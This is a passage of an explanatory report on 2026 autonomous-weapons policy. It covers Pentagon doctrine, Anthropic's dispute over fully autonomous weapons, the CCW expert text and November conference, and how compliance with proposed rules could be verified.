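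A Pentagon official said in response to the report that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the new chapter is about the future. But the Pentagon decides which decisions are "critical", and a human in the loop may have very little time to decide.

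On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. By early December there was apparently no public sign of a new version of Directive 3000.09. That is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because it had also kept the new targeting doctrine from the public. Until a new text appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the requirements for testing and senior review will remain.

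The Pentagon is meanwhile organising to use many more unmanned weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The mission statement she quotes covers building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, but not who will choose their targets, although many of the systems will presumably have human pilots.

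### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, whose Claude models are part of the Maven platform, fell out with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its technology. According to Bloomberg News, Anthropic insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

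The first reason could disappear as the models improve, but the second could remain even if a model never mislabelled anything. Anthropic may not intend the second reason to be permanent, however.

The Pentagon official's statement in June was about the department's AI in general, but it makes the dispute with Anthropic look narrower. If none of that AI selects targets, Anthropic's condition would not stop anything the Pentagon says it is doing now, and the two would be arguing mainly about future weapons like those in the April doctrine. They were still working together in June, when Bloomberg News described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran.

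Anthropic's condition can protect people only from weapons that use its models. A cheap drone can find a fuel tank without a large language model. The software in the Zaporizhzhia drones ran on a module that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars, so one company's refusal would not have prevented that attack.

### The experts' text of September 2026

The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent 30 days over three years on a text that might become the basis of a treaty. It officially finished on 4 September 2026, but the talks ran into the early hours of the next day. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock" on the evening of the 4th, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

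The states made important changes late in the process. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft from 7 July and a revised one from 3 September, the day before the official end. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

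An earlier draft by the expert group, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), noted that nothing was agreed until everything was. The ICRC says this draft limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. By July 2026 that limit had been removed, and the text contained no ban on targeting people. The ICRC asked the states to add both the limit and the ban. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) mentions neither in its summary of the final text.

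The states agreed that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. The chair says the text also specifies how people should exercise both, and requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. But Human Rights Watch reports that the states removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

The July draft had called for a weapon's identification, selection and attack functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. Testers can check reliability by counting mistakes, but it is harder to test whether someone "understands" a weapon. A commander might also understand his drone well enough to know that it often mistakes tractors for tanks. He would still have to follow the law of war, but the text would no longer set a separate standard of reliability.

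Governments also interpret human control differently. Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, stated for the record that human control need not be constant and direct in every phase of a weapon's use. It said the text allows autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. If other states apply the same reasoning to choosing targets, a commander could claim to exercise control by selecting an area and a type of object before launch.

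### Objections to a treaty

The text is not binding, and the US and Russia prefer national guidelines to a binding treaty, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The US also wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

Russia explained its objection in September. It said the law of war already applies in full to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further bans or restrictions. It agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. It also said autonomous weapons could greatly reduce the harm done in war, an argument similar to Arkin's.

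Russia is right that existing law applies. Attacking a purely civilian petrol station is illegal whether a pilot or a computer selects the tank. But existing law often depends on what a commander could reasonably have known, and a commander who uses an autonomous weapon has an easy excuse, because he didn't know what it would hit. A ban on using such weapons to hunt fuel tanks would be easier to apply than a test of what he should have expected. This is part of what Austria means when it asks for legal clarity. Austria also warns that the law as a whole will weaken if each state follows its own interpretation.

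The claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm supports allowing those that have been shown to do so, but it is a weak argument against a rule on reliability. A state could use the same tests to show that a weapon reduces harm and that it is reliable.

Supporters of a treaty also argue that time is short. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other groups warned that armies would soon depend on autonomous weapons and asked states to negotiate a protocol within a year. An army that has trained its soldiers around such weapons will be reluctant to give them up, especially if its enemies keep theirs. The ICRC blames the same reluctance for the survival of anti-personnel mines.

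### The November conference

The 128 states in the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and finished early on the 21st. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. The US, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so any one state could have blocked it.

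The states instead gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. Anews reports that in 2028 the group is expected to recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

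Support for a treaty has grown, though the published numbers measure different things. In September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, Anews reports. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters at the conference. The supporters did not all have the same treaty in mind, and a state can vote for negotiations without accepting the ICRC's bans.

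Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another forum, where a few countries could not block the start of talks. A treaty written there could be stricter, but it would bind only the states that joined. If the US, Russia and Israel stayed out, it would not restrict some of the armies most likely to use these weapons. It might still affect them if it also covered exports, because manufacturers in member states could no longer sell them parts.

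### A sentry gun and a fuel-tank drone

The rules lead to quite different results for a border gun that fires by itself and a drone sent to look for fuel tanks. Neither the ICRC's proposals nor the September text is binding.

| Rules | Gun that fires at people by itself | Drone that looks for fuel tanks |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC's proposals | Ban, because people trigger it | Ban, because fuel tanks are not normally military by nature |
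| US directive | Possible after testing and senior review | Possible after testing and senior review |
| September text | No specific ban on targeting people | No specific limit on the type of object |

The ICRC's ban would apply to a gun like the SGR-A1 if an operator only unlocks it at dusk and it then fires at anyone who approaches, but not if the operator decides on every shot. On the chair's reading of the September text, a gun with an automatic mode would count as autonomous even if the mode is unused. That would not make the gun illegal, because its owner could satisfy the requirement for human control by leaving the mode off.

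The September text also concerns only the law of war, because the states removed its references to the rest of international law. This matters for sentry guns at a border in peacetime. Brehm's objection to them rests on human rights law, which still applies but which the text does not reinforce.

Whether the September text covers the drone depends largely on how people choose its targets. The text applies if they choose a class of targets, but it may not if they choose a specific group. An army could therefore launch a drone at the four tanks behind one petrol station and argue that the text doesn't cover it, even though the software decides which tank to hit. The argument would be weaker if the software could attack any similar tank it found on the way.

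The ICRC's rules would be harder to evade. Besides limiting target types, they would prohibit using the drone where civilians are present, as they usually are at a petrol station in a city. An army could still attack a fuel depot that supplies enemy troops by sending a missile to fixed coordinates, because the missile would not be an autonomous weapon. The army would have to identify the depot beforehand and take responsibility for choosing it.

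### Checking compliance

An inspector could not tell from the outside whether either weapon obeyed the rules, because the difference may be only in the software.

If the gun's owner cooperated, an inspector could check whether the firing circuit runs through a key that a person must turn. The inspector could also move a heated dummy across the gun's field of view to see whether the gun fires. But the owner could switch off the automatic mode for the visit and restore it afterwards. The inspection would be more informative if the gun physically could not fire without the key and changing this required new hardware.

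The drone is harder to check because its target profile is in its software. Inspectors would want to read the list of target classes and run the model on test images. Turkey has stated that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data. Its concern is understandable, since an enemy who obtained the model could design an adversarial pattern to defeat it. Inspectors could test a sealed computer without copying its contents, but they would need a way to confirm that the army uses the same software in its other drones.

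States that belong to Protocol I must review the legality of their new weapons, and the ICRC wants them to repeat the review when a software change affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. Such reviews can find honest mistakes but are less useful for reassuring an adversary, because each state examines its own weapons and need not publish the results. Software can also change faster than it can be retested. Maven's engineers retrained their models overnight in 2022, while a new round of 3,000 trials could take weeks.

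Physical limits are easier to verify. A missile that homes in on radar signals and carries no camera cannot recognise a person. A small drone's battery limits how long it can search, but not very strictly. At 31 metres a second, the speed given earlier for attack drones, a drone can cover 37 kilometres in 20 minutes.

Investigators can sometimes learn more after an attack, as they did from the unencrypted modules that Ukraine recovered. A treaty could require armies to record who approved each target, when, and with what information, and to store a copy outside the weapon. The record could be false, but investigators could compare it with radio signals, wreckage and witness accounts. The July draft included a traceability requirement that could have supported such a rule, but the states removed it in September.
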